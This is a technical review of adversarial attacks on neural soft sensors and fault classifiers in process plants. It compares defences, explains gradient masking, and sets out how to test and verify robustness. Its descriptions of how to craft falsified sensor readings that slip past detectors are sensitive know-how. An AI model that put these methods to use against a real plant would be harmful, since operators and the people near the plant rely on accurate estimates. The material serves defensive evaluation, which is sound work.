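The broadest comparison of defences on process data covers fault classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, by Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, trained three networks to classify readings from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant as normal operation or one of 28 faults. It measured accuracy, the share of readings classified correctly, which can't be converted directly into a soft sensor's MAE.

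Each input covers 52 variables over 32 time steps, or 1,664 numbers. An attacker may change all of them, each by up to a budget that ranges from 0.015 to 0.30 standard deviations. On clean data, the fully connected network (3.5 million parameters) had an accuracy of 0.89, the recurrent network (205,000 parameters) 0.91 and the temporal convolutional network (152,000 parameters) 0.90.

The six attacks were:

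- random noise, which moves each number up or down by the full budget;
- the one-step fast gradient sign method;
- projected gradient descent, its iterative version;
- DeepFool, which heads for the nearest boundary between classes;
- the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that alters the class;
- a transfer attack, which applies the one-step method to a substitute network.

Adversarial training, an autoencoder, quantisation and a gradient penalty work as described in earlier sections. The fifth defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network on softened class probabilities from the first. Pozdnyakov and colleagues also combined one-step adversarial training with quantisation. They chose the settings using the convolutional network, whose accuracy on clean data varied as follows.

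| Defence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| One-step adversarial training, budget 0.1 | 0.90 |
| One-step adversarial training, budgets up to 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Iterative adversarial training, budget 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Iterative adversarial training, budgets up to 0.3 | 0.77 |
| Autoencoder, classifier not retrained | 0.75 |
| Autoencoder, classifier retrained | 0.77 |
| Quantisation to 4, 32 or 256 levels | 0.76, 0.82, 0.90 |
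| Combination with 32 levels | 0.79 |
| Combination with 256 levels | 0.89 |

Pozdnyakov and colleagues found that a model given one-step training at a single budget of 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 0.90, with no apparent loss, but no protection at 0.05 or 0.2. A model that withstood all changes up to 0.1 would also have withstood changes of 0.05, so this one had probably learned to recognise one-step alterations of exactly the size it trained on. Its clean accuracy is therefore not a measure of how real protection at 0.1 affects performance on clean data. Iterative training at the same budget reduced clean accuracy by 0.12.

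The next table gives the accuracy of the convolutional network at the largest budget, 0.30. Adversarial training here is the iterative version with many budgets, quantisation uses 32 levels, and the combination uses one-step training at 0.1.

| Defence | Random noise | One-step | Transfer | Iterative | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
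| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Quantisation | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Distillation | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Combination | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The distilled network kept an accuracy of 0.87 under the one-step attack but fell to 0.42 under random noise of the same size, as did the unprotected network. Distillation had not made the network less sensitive, and Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe it as a gradient masking technique. The gradient penalty helped against random noise and at small budgets, but at a budget of 0.30 it left the network less accurate than the unprotected one under four of the six attacks.

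An attacker can choose the method, so the lowest accuracy across the six attacks is a fairer summary. Each cell below shows this lowest accuracy for budgets of 0.06 and 0.30.

| Defence | Fully connected | Recurrent | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.41, 0.14 | 0.42, 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.72 | 0.76, 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.74, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.53 |
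| Quantisation | 0.57, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.29 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.45, 0.18 | 0.43, 0.12 | 0.50, 0.05 |
| Distillation | 0.46, 0.24 | 0.47, 0.32 | 0.41, 0.23 |
| Combination | 0.54, 0.44 | 0.62, 0.39 | 0.68, 0.42 |

Adversarial training over many budgets did best on all three networks, and the autoencoder nearly matched it at 0.06. Both methods lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy by 0.13. The combination lost only 0.01 on clean data but gave much weaker protection, especially against the iterative attack.

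Whether a loss of 0.13 is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. At a budget of 0.06, adversarial training raises the convolutional network's average accuracy only if an attacker alters more than about 28% of the samples. For the combination, the threshold is about 4%. Average accuracy is a weak guide, though, because an attacker can wait for the moment when a missed fault does the most harm.

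It isn't clear how much of the 0.13 was unavoidable. Several quite different defences had clean accuracies between 0.75 and 0.79, so they may all have lost the ability to diagnose the same hard-to-see faults. If a fault moves the readings by less than the budget, no classifier can both diagnose it and ignore every alteration of that size. Accuracy for each fault would settle the question, but the published tables average over all faults.

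Some of the loss may also come from giving altered and unaltered samples equal weight. In tests on images, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained across several budgets and then gave unaltered images more weight. On one standard dataset, this raised a smaller network's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and its accuracy at the largest budget from 43.5% to 44.9%. For a larger network, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but accuracy at the largest budget fell by 1.6 points.

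Results from a simulator may not carry over to a real plant either. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, applied the same kinds of disturbance to data from a simulated chemical process and a working sodium test facility, and compared 11 attack detectors at a fixed rate of false alarms. Detectors that did well on one process tended to do well on the other, but detection rates were lower on the real plant, and the size of the drop varied with the detector and the disturbance. If defences behave the same way, the ranking in the table is more trustworthy than the size of the losses.

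### How a plant should judge the cost

Soft sensor papers usually report averages over a whole test set. *KANS* (2025), which presents a soft sensor based on a graph network, uses four typical measures: root mean squared error and mean absolute error, both divided by the range of the primary variable, along with $R^2$ and the mean percentage error. These averages hide how much error protection adds at the operating points where it adds the most. In the single-input example with a budget of 0.3, the fitted slope is 0.907 instead of 1, so the added error grows with the distance from average operation.

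| Distance of the reading from its mean | Added bias | Increase in clean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 86% |

The average increase in error is 9.5%. A plant spends most of its time in the conditions near the top of this table, while start-ups, grade changes and off-specification product belong near the bottom. Engineers should therefore calculate the error separately for each product grade and for the transitions between grades.

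The operating regime can affect a soft sensor's error more than corruption of the readings does. On the thickener data of Zong and colleagues, one uncorrected recurrent network had an MAE of 0.0147 on the ordinary test set and 0.0080 on the artificially corrupted one. The sample counts suggest that the corrupted set consists of nine altered copies of a single scenario, perhaps one close to the training conditions, and that the ordinary set covers 13 scenarios, most of them far from those conditions. The average error on either set would therefore be a poor guide to the error on the other.

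Operating regimes also change after a model has passed its tests. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* lists feedstock changes, maintenance and new control policies among the reasons a validated soft sensor drifts. A protected model that responds too little to its inputs may follow these changes less well, so the plant should test it on data collected after such a change, not only on random samples from the training period.

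Choosing a model type, like choosing a defence, can mean weighing clean accuracy against robustness. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) compares four regression models for a fusion device under sensor faults. The transformer had the lowest clean error, 0.470, but a robustness score of only 0.765, whereas XGBoost had a slightly higher error of 0.494 and the best score, 0.841. Four models are too few to establish a general trade-off, and the convolutional network had both the highest clean error (0.528) and the lowest score (0.764). Still, the comparison shows that a plant could get a more fault-tolerant model without any special training by giving up a little clean accuracy.

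When a product has a specification limit, the direction of an error matters. Shrinking the slope pulls every estimate towards the mean, so the model underestimates high impurity. Suppose C5 in the LPG averages 1.0% and the limit is 2.0%. With a slope of 0.907, readings that correspond to 2.1% produce an estimate just below 2.0%, and the product appears to meet the specification. The plant could rescale the estimates to remove this bias, but that would restore the original slope and undo the protection. It could instead act at an estimate of 1.9%, which means always running further from the limit. The plant can weigh the cost of that margin against the risk of an attack more easily than it can weigh a percentage change in MAE.

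Few plants have enough laboratory results to measure these effects precisely. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, an MAE from 50 test samples has a standard error of about 11%. The Tüpras refinery had 14 off-specification results in total, and with that many samples the standard error is about 20%. Testing both models on the same samples reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them, but a 5% loss of accuracy near the limit could still go unnoticed. To measure that loss, a plant would have to take extra laboratory samples during grade changes and whenever the product is close to its limit.

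## Whether the defences were tested against more than their own attacks

A plant can measure how much a defence reduces accuracy on clean data by running ordinary test samples through the defended and undefended models. Protection is harder to measure because the tester must first find the most harmful alteration within the perturbation budget. If the search is weak or runs on the wrong model, the published error under attack is too low.

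### Old attacks on a new model

A common shortcut is to compute the altered readings once, on the undefended model or a substitute for it, and reuse them on the defended model. The two thermocouples from the earlier example show how this can mislead. With coefficients of 1.8 and −1.0 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, the most harmful alteration raises the first reading, lowers the second and shifts the estimate by 0.14. Suppose a defence changes the coefficients to 0.4 and 0.4. The old alteration now has no effect, because the two changes cancel, and the defended model looks invulnerable. An attacker who searches again can still shift the estimate by 0.04 by raising both readings, a smaller weakness that the replayed attack does not reveal.

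An adaptive attack avoids this error because its designer knows the defence and runs the search against the defended model. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 publications on attacks against models that take tabular data, as soft sensors do. They recommend testing attacks on both defended and undefended models, and designing the attack around the defence in place.

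The table below applies this standard to the published tests. It includes two studies that used adversarial examples to prepare a model for faults or noise, *A zero shot soft sensor modeling approach* (2023) and *Adversarial training-based denoising autoencoder for robustness against industrial data noise*. The last row covers fault classifiers for comparison.

| Study | Trained on | Tested against | New search on the defended model | Budgets | Processes |
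|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, silicon crystals | HGAA or KGAA | HGAA, KGAA, IDAO, RNAA | None described | One for HGAA, 0.05 of each range | 1 |
| Guo and colleagues, preheater rotor | Small alterations | IDAO, KGAA, HGAA, KAGAN | Probably none | Small and large | 1 |
| *A zero shot soft sensor modeling approach* | Adversarial examples | Sensor faults | No attack tested | – | 2 |
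| *Adversarial training-based denoising autoencoder* | Gradient attack | Noise | No attack tested | – | 2 |
| Wong and colleagues, fuel injection | A computed bound | Random noise, gradient attack, exact worst case | Yes | One | 1 |
| *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* | One-step or iterative attacks | Six attacks | Yes, at least for distillation | 0.015 to 0.30 standard deviations | 1 |

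The silicon study lists one set of altered samples per attack and the errors of all four models on that set. Guo and colleagues searched for these samples using a substitute model they had trained to match the accuracy of the *original* soft sensor. The rotor results have the same layout, so a new search there is unlikely.

The distilled fault classifier had an accuracy of 0.87 under the one-step attack, which was computed on the classifier itself, and 0.26 under the transfer attack, which was computed on another network. The one-step attack would probably have lowered accuracy by a similar amount if it had also been computed on another network.

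Zhuo and colleagues report that adversarial training protects fault classifiers against their one-variable attack, both on Tennessee Eastman data and on a steel-plate dataset. The attack is unusually hard to notice because the variable is selected so that the altered sample does not stand out when engineers plot the data in a few dimensions. But this result comes from testing the classifiers against the same attack used to generate the adversarial training examples.

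The hard sensitivity limits described earlier do not need an entry in the table, because their guarantee follows from the weights and holds for any attack.

### Different names, similar attacks

Four attacks test a defence broadly only if they differ enough from the training attack in their aim, their search method and the model they search on.

KGAA has the same objective as HGAA and differs only in its search, so training a model on HGAA already exposes it to very similar attacks. IDAO has a different aim, and KAGAN uses a different search method, although it still relies on process knowledge. Neither study describes an attack that searches on the defended model.

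The rotor results follow these differences, as the silicon results did. Feature anchoring reduced the error by 70% under HGAA and 53% under KGAA, but by only 33% under IDAO and 30% under KAGAN. The comparison is rough because the sizes of the alterations may differ between attacks. Still, KGAA is better counted as a variant of the training attack, and IDAO and KAGAN as better evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

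### Leaving the readings alone

One check needs no new experiment. An attacker may always choose to change nothing, because an alteration of size zero is within every budget. For any sample,

$$\max_{\|e\|\le\delta}\,|y-f(x+e)| \;\ge\; |y-f(x)| .$$

The same holds after averaging over samples, so worst-case error can never be below clean error on the same samples. If a published error under attack is lower than the clean error, the attack did not find the worst case.

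The silicon model with ordinary adversarial training fails this check because its error is 1.7 thousandths under HGAA but 3.4 thousandths on unaltered readings. Guo and colleagues define the altered samples as altered versions of the unaltered ones, so both errors should come from the same samples. However, a plot in the same paper shows 200 unaltered samples followed by 200 altered ones from the other half of the test set. If the averages also used separate halves, the error under HGAA might be lower because that half is easier to predict. But the domain-adaptive model has errors of 1.0 and 1.1 thousandths on the same two sets, which suggests that the halves are about equally hard.

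The match is less certain for the rotor. Its clean samples differ from row to row, and the published results do not show that each row's altered samples come from that row's clean samples.

Even so, a mismatch would have to be very large to explain the figures. The feature-anchored model's error is 0.0136 under HGAA, against 0.0338 on clean readings. For it to pass the check, its clean error on the samples that HGAA altered would have to be 0.0136 or less, but its clean errors on the four published sets lie between 0.0328 and 0.0386. The pattern is also too regular to come from chance differences between samples, since the original model passes for all four attacks and both the standard and feature-anchored models fail for all four.

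Counting "no change" as one of the attacks gives a less favourable picture of the defences. On the silicon data, ordinary adversarial training appears to cut the HGAA error from 3.1 to 1.7 thousandths. The retrained model's worst-case error is in fact at least 3.4, so the test shows no improvement. For the anchored rotor model under HGAA, the largest recorded error falls from 0.0446 to 0.0338, a reduction of 24% instead of 70%. For the other three attacks, the reductions shrink from between 30% and 53% to between 8% and 16%. (These rotor figures assume that the clean errors are typical of the altered samples too.)

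A failed check shows only that the error under attack is not an estimate of the worst case, so the defence may still be useful. Passing is also weak evidence, because an attack that never changed a reading would pass every time.

### The case for plausible attacks

Guo and colleagues would probably reply that they set out to find a plausible false estimate, not the largest error. They also assume an outside attacker who does not know the soft sensor's structure or parameters and works from intercepted data.

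A test can reasonably require plausible estimates and still search for the largest error. In the earlier example, the true value is 0.150 and the mechanistic value is 0.147, so an attack that aims at the mechanistic value causes an error of 0.003. If operators accept any estimate within 0.005 of the mechanistic value, they would also accept 0.142, which has an error of 0.008. The attack should therefore maximise the error subject to $|f(x+e)-y_m|\le\tau$, where $\tau$ is the operators' tolerance. If the model's output can reach the edge of that range, the worst plausible error is $|y_m-y|+\tau$.

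The silicon study assumes an intruder who intercepts data on a transmission link and uses it to train the substitute. Once the plant installs the defended soft sensor, the same link carries the defended estimates. A realistic intruder would then mount an adaptive attack by training a new substitute on those estimates and searching again. Training it would take little extra work, since the substitute is a small network.

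*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that tests classifiers with several attacks, most of which need only the model's outputs. AURORA gives less weight to unrealistic alterations. It reports both an overall score and a worst-case score based on the most effective attack for each objective.

AURORA's rule for what counts as realistic would not transfer directly to a soft sensor. For purely numerical inputs, the rule starts to reduce an alteration's weight when the alteration's size exceeds the sum of the inputs' absolute medians. Standardised readings have medians near zero, so almost any alteration would lose weight. With eight readings scaled to 0–1 and medians of 0.5, the threshold would be 4, but the largest possible distance is 2.8, so no alteration would lose weight. A plant would do better to use its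 own alarm limits and the mechanistic model.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can make even an attack on the right model fail. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an accidental case in classifiers trained on voting data. Some of the networks often gave probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic turned their gradients into zeros, which stalled the gradient attack. A modified loss function fixed the attack.

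The same can happen in regression. Suppose part of a soft sensor computes $\tanh(250x)$ and a scaled reading $x$ is 0.04. The function's input is then 10, and its output rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. Software that computes the slope as $1-\tanh^2$ therefore returns exactly zero. A gradient attack that starts at this reading does not move, so the tester records no damage, even though lowering the reading by 0.05 would change the output from 1 to −0.99.

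Several symptoms can reveal the problem:

- The gradient is exactly zero, or extremely small, for many samples.
- The error under attack falls when the budget grows. A larger budget includes every alteration in a smaller one, so the worst-case error cannot fall.
- Random noise, a transfer attack or another attack that does not use the model's gradient does more damage than a gradient attack of the same size.
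- The estimate remains accurate when the budget covers the whole range of every input. At that point, the attacker can replace the readings with those from any other moment in the plant's history.

*DRIFT* (2025) adds a direct test, which compares the computed gradient with the change in the loss when the inputs move slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction. It uses ten directions per sample and steps between 0.0001 and 0.01. The test detects wrongly computed gradients, but it would miss the fault in the $\tanh$ example, where the function really is flat near the reading. Even a step of 0.01 gives a slope of only 0.00003 there, while a step of 0.05, the size of the budget, gives a slope of 20. A tester should therefore include at least one step as large as the budget.

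Adversarial training can itself produce the masking described earlier. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review combined with a testing tool, cites a case in which some settings of the TRADES objective cause masking, so the trained model appears more robust than it is.

### Defences that later attacks broke

In image classification, defensive distillation at first seemed to reduce sensitivity to gradient attacks. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that it did not stop, as *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) recounts. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partially, under the conditions the defences' designers had chosen.

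Researchers responded by standardising the tests. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, runs several complementary attacks with fixed settings, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under AutoAttack. Fixed settings matter because poorly chosen ones make a defence look stronger than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few iterations, an unsuitable step size and the wrong loss function among the common mistakes.

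Current studies usually combine a strong gradient attack with one that needs no gradients. Yadav and colleagues tested their kernel classifiers with AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size automatically, and repeated the tests with SPSA, a gradient-free attack, to check for gradient masking.

Defences that clean the input need particularly careful testing. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, did well when the attack computed gradients through the compression step, but failed against black-box attacks and against gradient attacks that approximated that step. Another defence lost only a little accuracy under any of the attacks, and the attack with true gradients was the strongest or close to it, which is good evidence that its robustness was real. But at the largest attack budget, the approximate gradient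 sometimes did more damage than the true one, so a tester needs to try both.

Diffusion-based defences are also hard to test because they clean the input in many steps. *Auto-ART* cites a finding that common implementations compute incorrect gradients through those steps, and a tool, DiffBreak, that corrects them. An older test of such a defence may therefore have used a faulty attack without the testers knowing.

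Testing against a wide range of attacks also changes the conclusions. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 image models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When each image was scored by its worst result across all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, even where average robustness had improved. For a soft sensor, the equivalent of random guessing is a model that always predicts the training mean, which no attack on the inputs can affect. If a defended model's worst-case error is larger than the error of always predicting the mean, the plant would be better off with no soft sensor during an attack.

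### A sound test for a regression model

Regression makes part of the test easier than it is for classifiers. For a given sample, the largest error occurs at either the highest or the lowest estimate that the attacker can produce, so

$$\max_{\|e\|\le\delta}|y-f(x+e)| = \max\bigl(f_{\max}-y,\; y-f_{\min}\bigr).$$

The tester can search for $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ separately by following the gradient of the output. This search needs no laboratory value and avoids the zero gradient of squared error where the model fits perfectly. It also covers errors in both directions, which matters when underestimating an impurity is more dangerous than overestimating it.

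1. Run a gradient search on the defended model, for example with 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. For 400 samples and both directions, that is 1.6 million gradient calculations. A network the size of the silicon soft sensor needs about 30 billion multiplications for these, perhaps a minute's work for an ordinary computer. The published HGAA test used 20 steps.
2. Run attacks that do not use gradients. With eight readings and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, there are only 256 ways to move every reading up or down by the full amount, and the tester can try them all. This gives the exact answer whenever the estimate always rises, or always falls, with each reading.
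3. Fit a new substitute to the defended model's estimates and transfer an attack from it.
4. Repeat everything at several budgets, from well below the expected threat up to the full range of the readings. Plot the error against the budget.
5. For each sample, keep the largest error from any attack, including no alteration, and only then average over the samples.

Trying every combination is impossible for a model with 33 inputs, which has 8.6 billion of them. SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, is practical at that size. It draws a vector $\Delta$ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, and estimates the gradient as

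$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+c\Delta)-f(x-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta .$$

Each SPSA estimate takes two model evaluations, however many inputs there are. Because the step $c$ can be large, SPSA can also escape flat regions such as the one in the $\tanh$ example.

When a soft sensor uses past readings, the tester should alter the original time series and build the model's inputs from the altered series. In the debutanizer model, for example, a falsified reading remains among the inputs for seven time steps. An attack that chooses new alterations for every estimate would change past readings each time, which a real intruder may not be able to do.

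If the plant uses a denoiser, the tester has to include it when computing the attack. Ordinary gradients usually suffice for a denoising autoencoder. For rounding, the tester usually rounds as normal when computing the estimate but treats the rounding step as having slope 1 when computing the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the tester averages the gradient over many draws, since the gradient from a single draw could point in almost any direction.

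Detectors should also be tested against attacks designed to evade them. The rotor study's detector caught nearly all the large alterations, but there is no sign that those attacks were designed to avoid it. An adaptive attacker would look for the most harmful alteration that stays below the alarm threshold.

Ghafouri and colleagues built their detection method around such an attacker. To attack neural network detectors, they replace each network with a straight-line approximation near the current readings and solve for the best small change that triggers no alarm. They then check the result on the real networks. If an alarm sounds, they halve the step and try again. The defender then lowers the alarm thresholds that limit the most damaging attacks and raises others to keep the number of false alarms close to the original. The attacker searches again with the new thresholds. Ghafouri and colleagues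 report that this considerably reduced the harm from hidden attacks with little increase in false alarms. Their method protects the sensor readings themselves, but the same exchange between attacker and defender would suit a soft sensor with a detector in front of it.

### Computing the worst case exactly

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, however thorough the search. Verification computes an upper bound on the error that any alteration within the budget can cause.

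The simplest version carries intervals through the network. If each reading can move by up to 0.05, the software works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer can take, then does the same for each later layer up to the output. The resulting limits are always valid but can be wider than the true range. For example, the function $|x|$ is the sum of two ReLU units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For $x$ between −0.05 and 0.05, each unit lies between 0 and 0.05, so the interval method gives an upper limit of 0.10. The true maximum is 0.05, because the two units are never active together.

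Splitting the problem removes the slack. If $x$ is positive, the second unit is zero and the maximum is 0.05. If $x$ is negative, the first unit is zero and the maximum is again 0.05. Exact verification does this for the whole network. Many ReLU units stay on, or stay off, for every alteration within a small budget, and those act as simple linear functions. Only the undecided units need splitting. For a unit with input $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$ and output $v$, an integer program uses a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

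$$v\ge0,\qquad v\ge z,\qquad v\le u\,a,\qquad v\le z-l(1-a).$$

These conditions force $v=z$ when $a=1$ and $v=0$ when $a=0$. The solver then finds the highest and lowest output over all alterations and all settings of the $a$ variables. Twenty undecided units have about a million combinations, but the solver can discard most of them in large groups.

Wong and colleagues did this for their fuel injection sensor, which has 32 hidden units, in about one second per sample. The silicon soft sensor has 170 hidden units, all ReLU, so the same equations describe it exactly.

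Work outside process control suggests that networks of this size can be verified. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Some checks took hours, but they covered much larger regions of input than a budget of 0.05 around one sample. Verifying a few hundred silicon samples should therefore be feasible, although the time depends on how many units are undecided at the chosen budget. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns an upper bound on the error. The true worst-case error must lie between the error found by the strongest attack and that bound.

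For a soft sensor of this size, exact verification would settle most doubts about the published tests. It would give one worst-case figure for each model and perturbation budget, replacing the comparison of HGAA, KGAA, IDAO and RNAA, and would not require a judgement about which attack is realistic. It would be much harder to apply to a large recurrent network or a diffusion-based denoiser.

### Attacks from generative models

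The choice of test attacks matters more as new kinds of attack appear. *A novel adversarial attack method for time series regression* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to alter a time series so that the cumulative effect on a regression model's output is as large as possible within set limits. The paper tests the attack on a NASA dataset on aircraft engines, with two types of neural network as targets.

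In 2026, Jiang, Fan and colleagues published a different type of attack on soft sensors, which is diffusion-based. An attacker can use a diffusion model to produce false readings that keep the normal relations between temperatures, pressures and flows while pushing the estimate towards a false value. A denoiser leaves such readings largely unchanged, and they are also hard to catch with a detector that looks for unusual combinations of readings.

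Defences trained on gradient attacks may also be poorly prepared for attacks generated by a diffusion model. HGAA's direction hardly changes from one step to the next, so it probably shifts most readings by almost exactly the full 0.05, up or down. A network can learn to undo such a regular pattern without becoming less sensitive in general, but a diffusion model's alterations need not have that pattern.

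Of the attacks in the rotor tests, KAGAN is the closest to a diffusion model, since it also generates its alterations with a network. Feature anchoring helped least against KAGAN, and the detector missed it most often, though the margins were small. A test with a diffusion model would be more informative if the attacker trained or guided that model using the defended soft sensor's estimates. Otherwise, as in the existing tests, the alterations would be designed for a model that the plant no longer uses.
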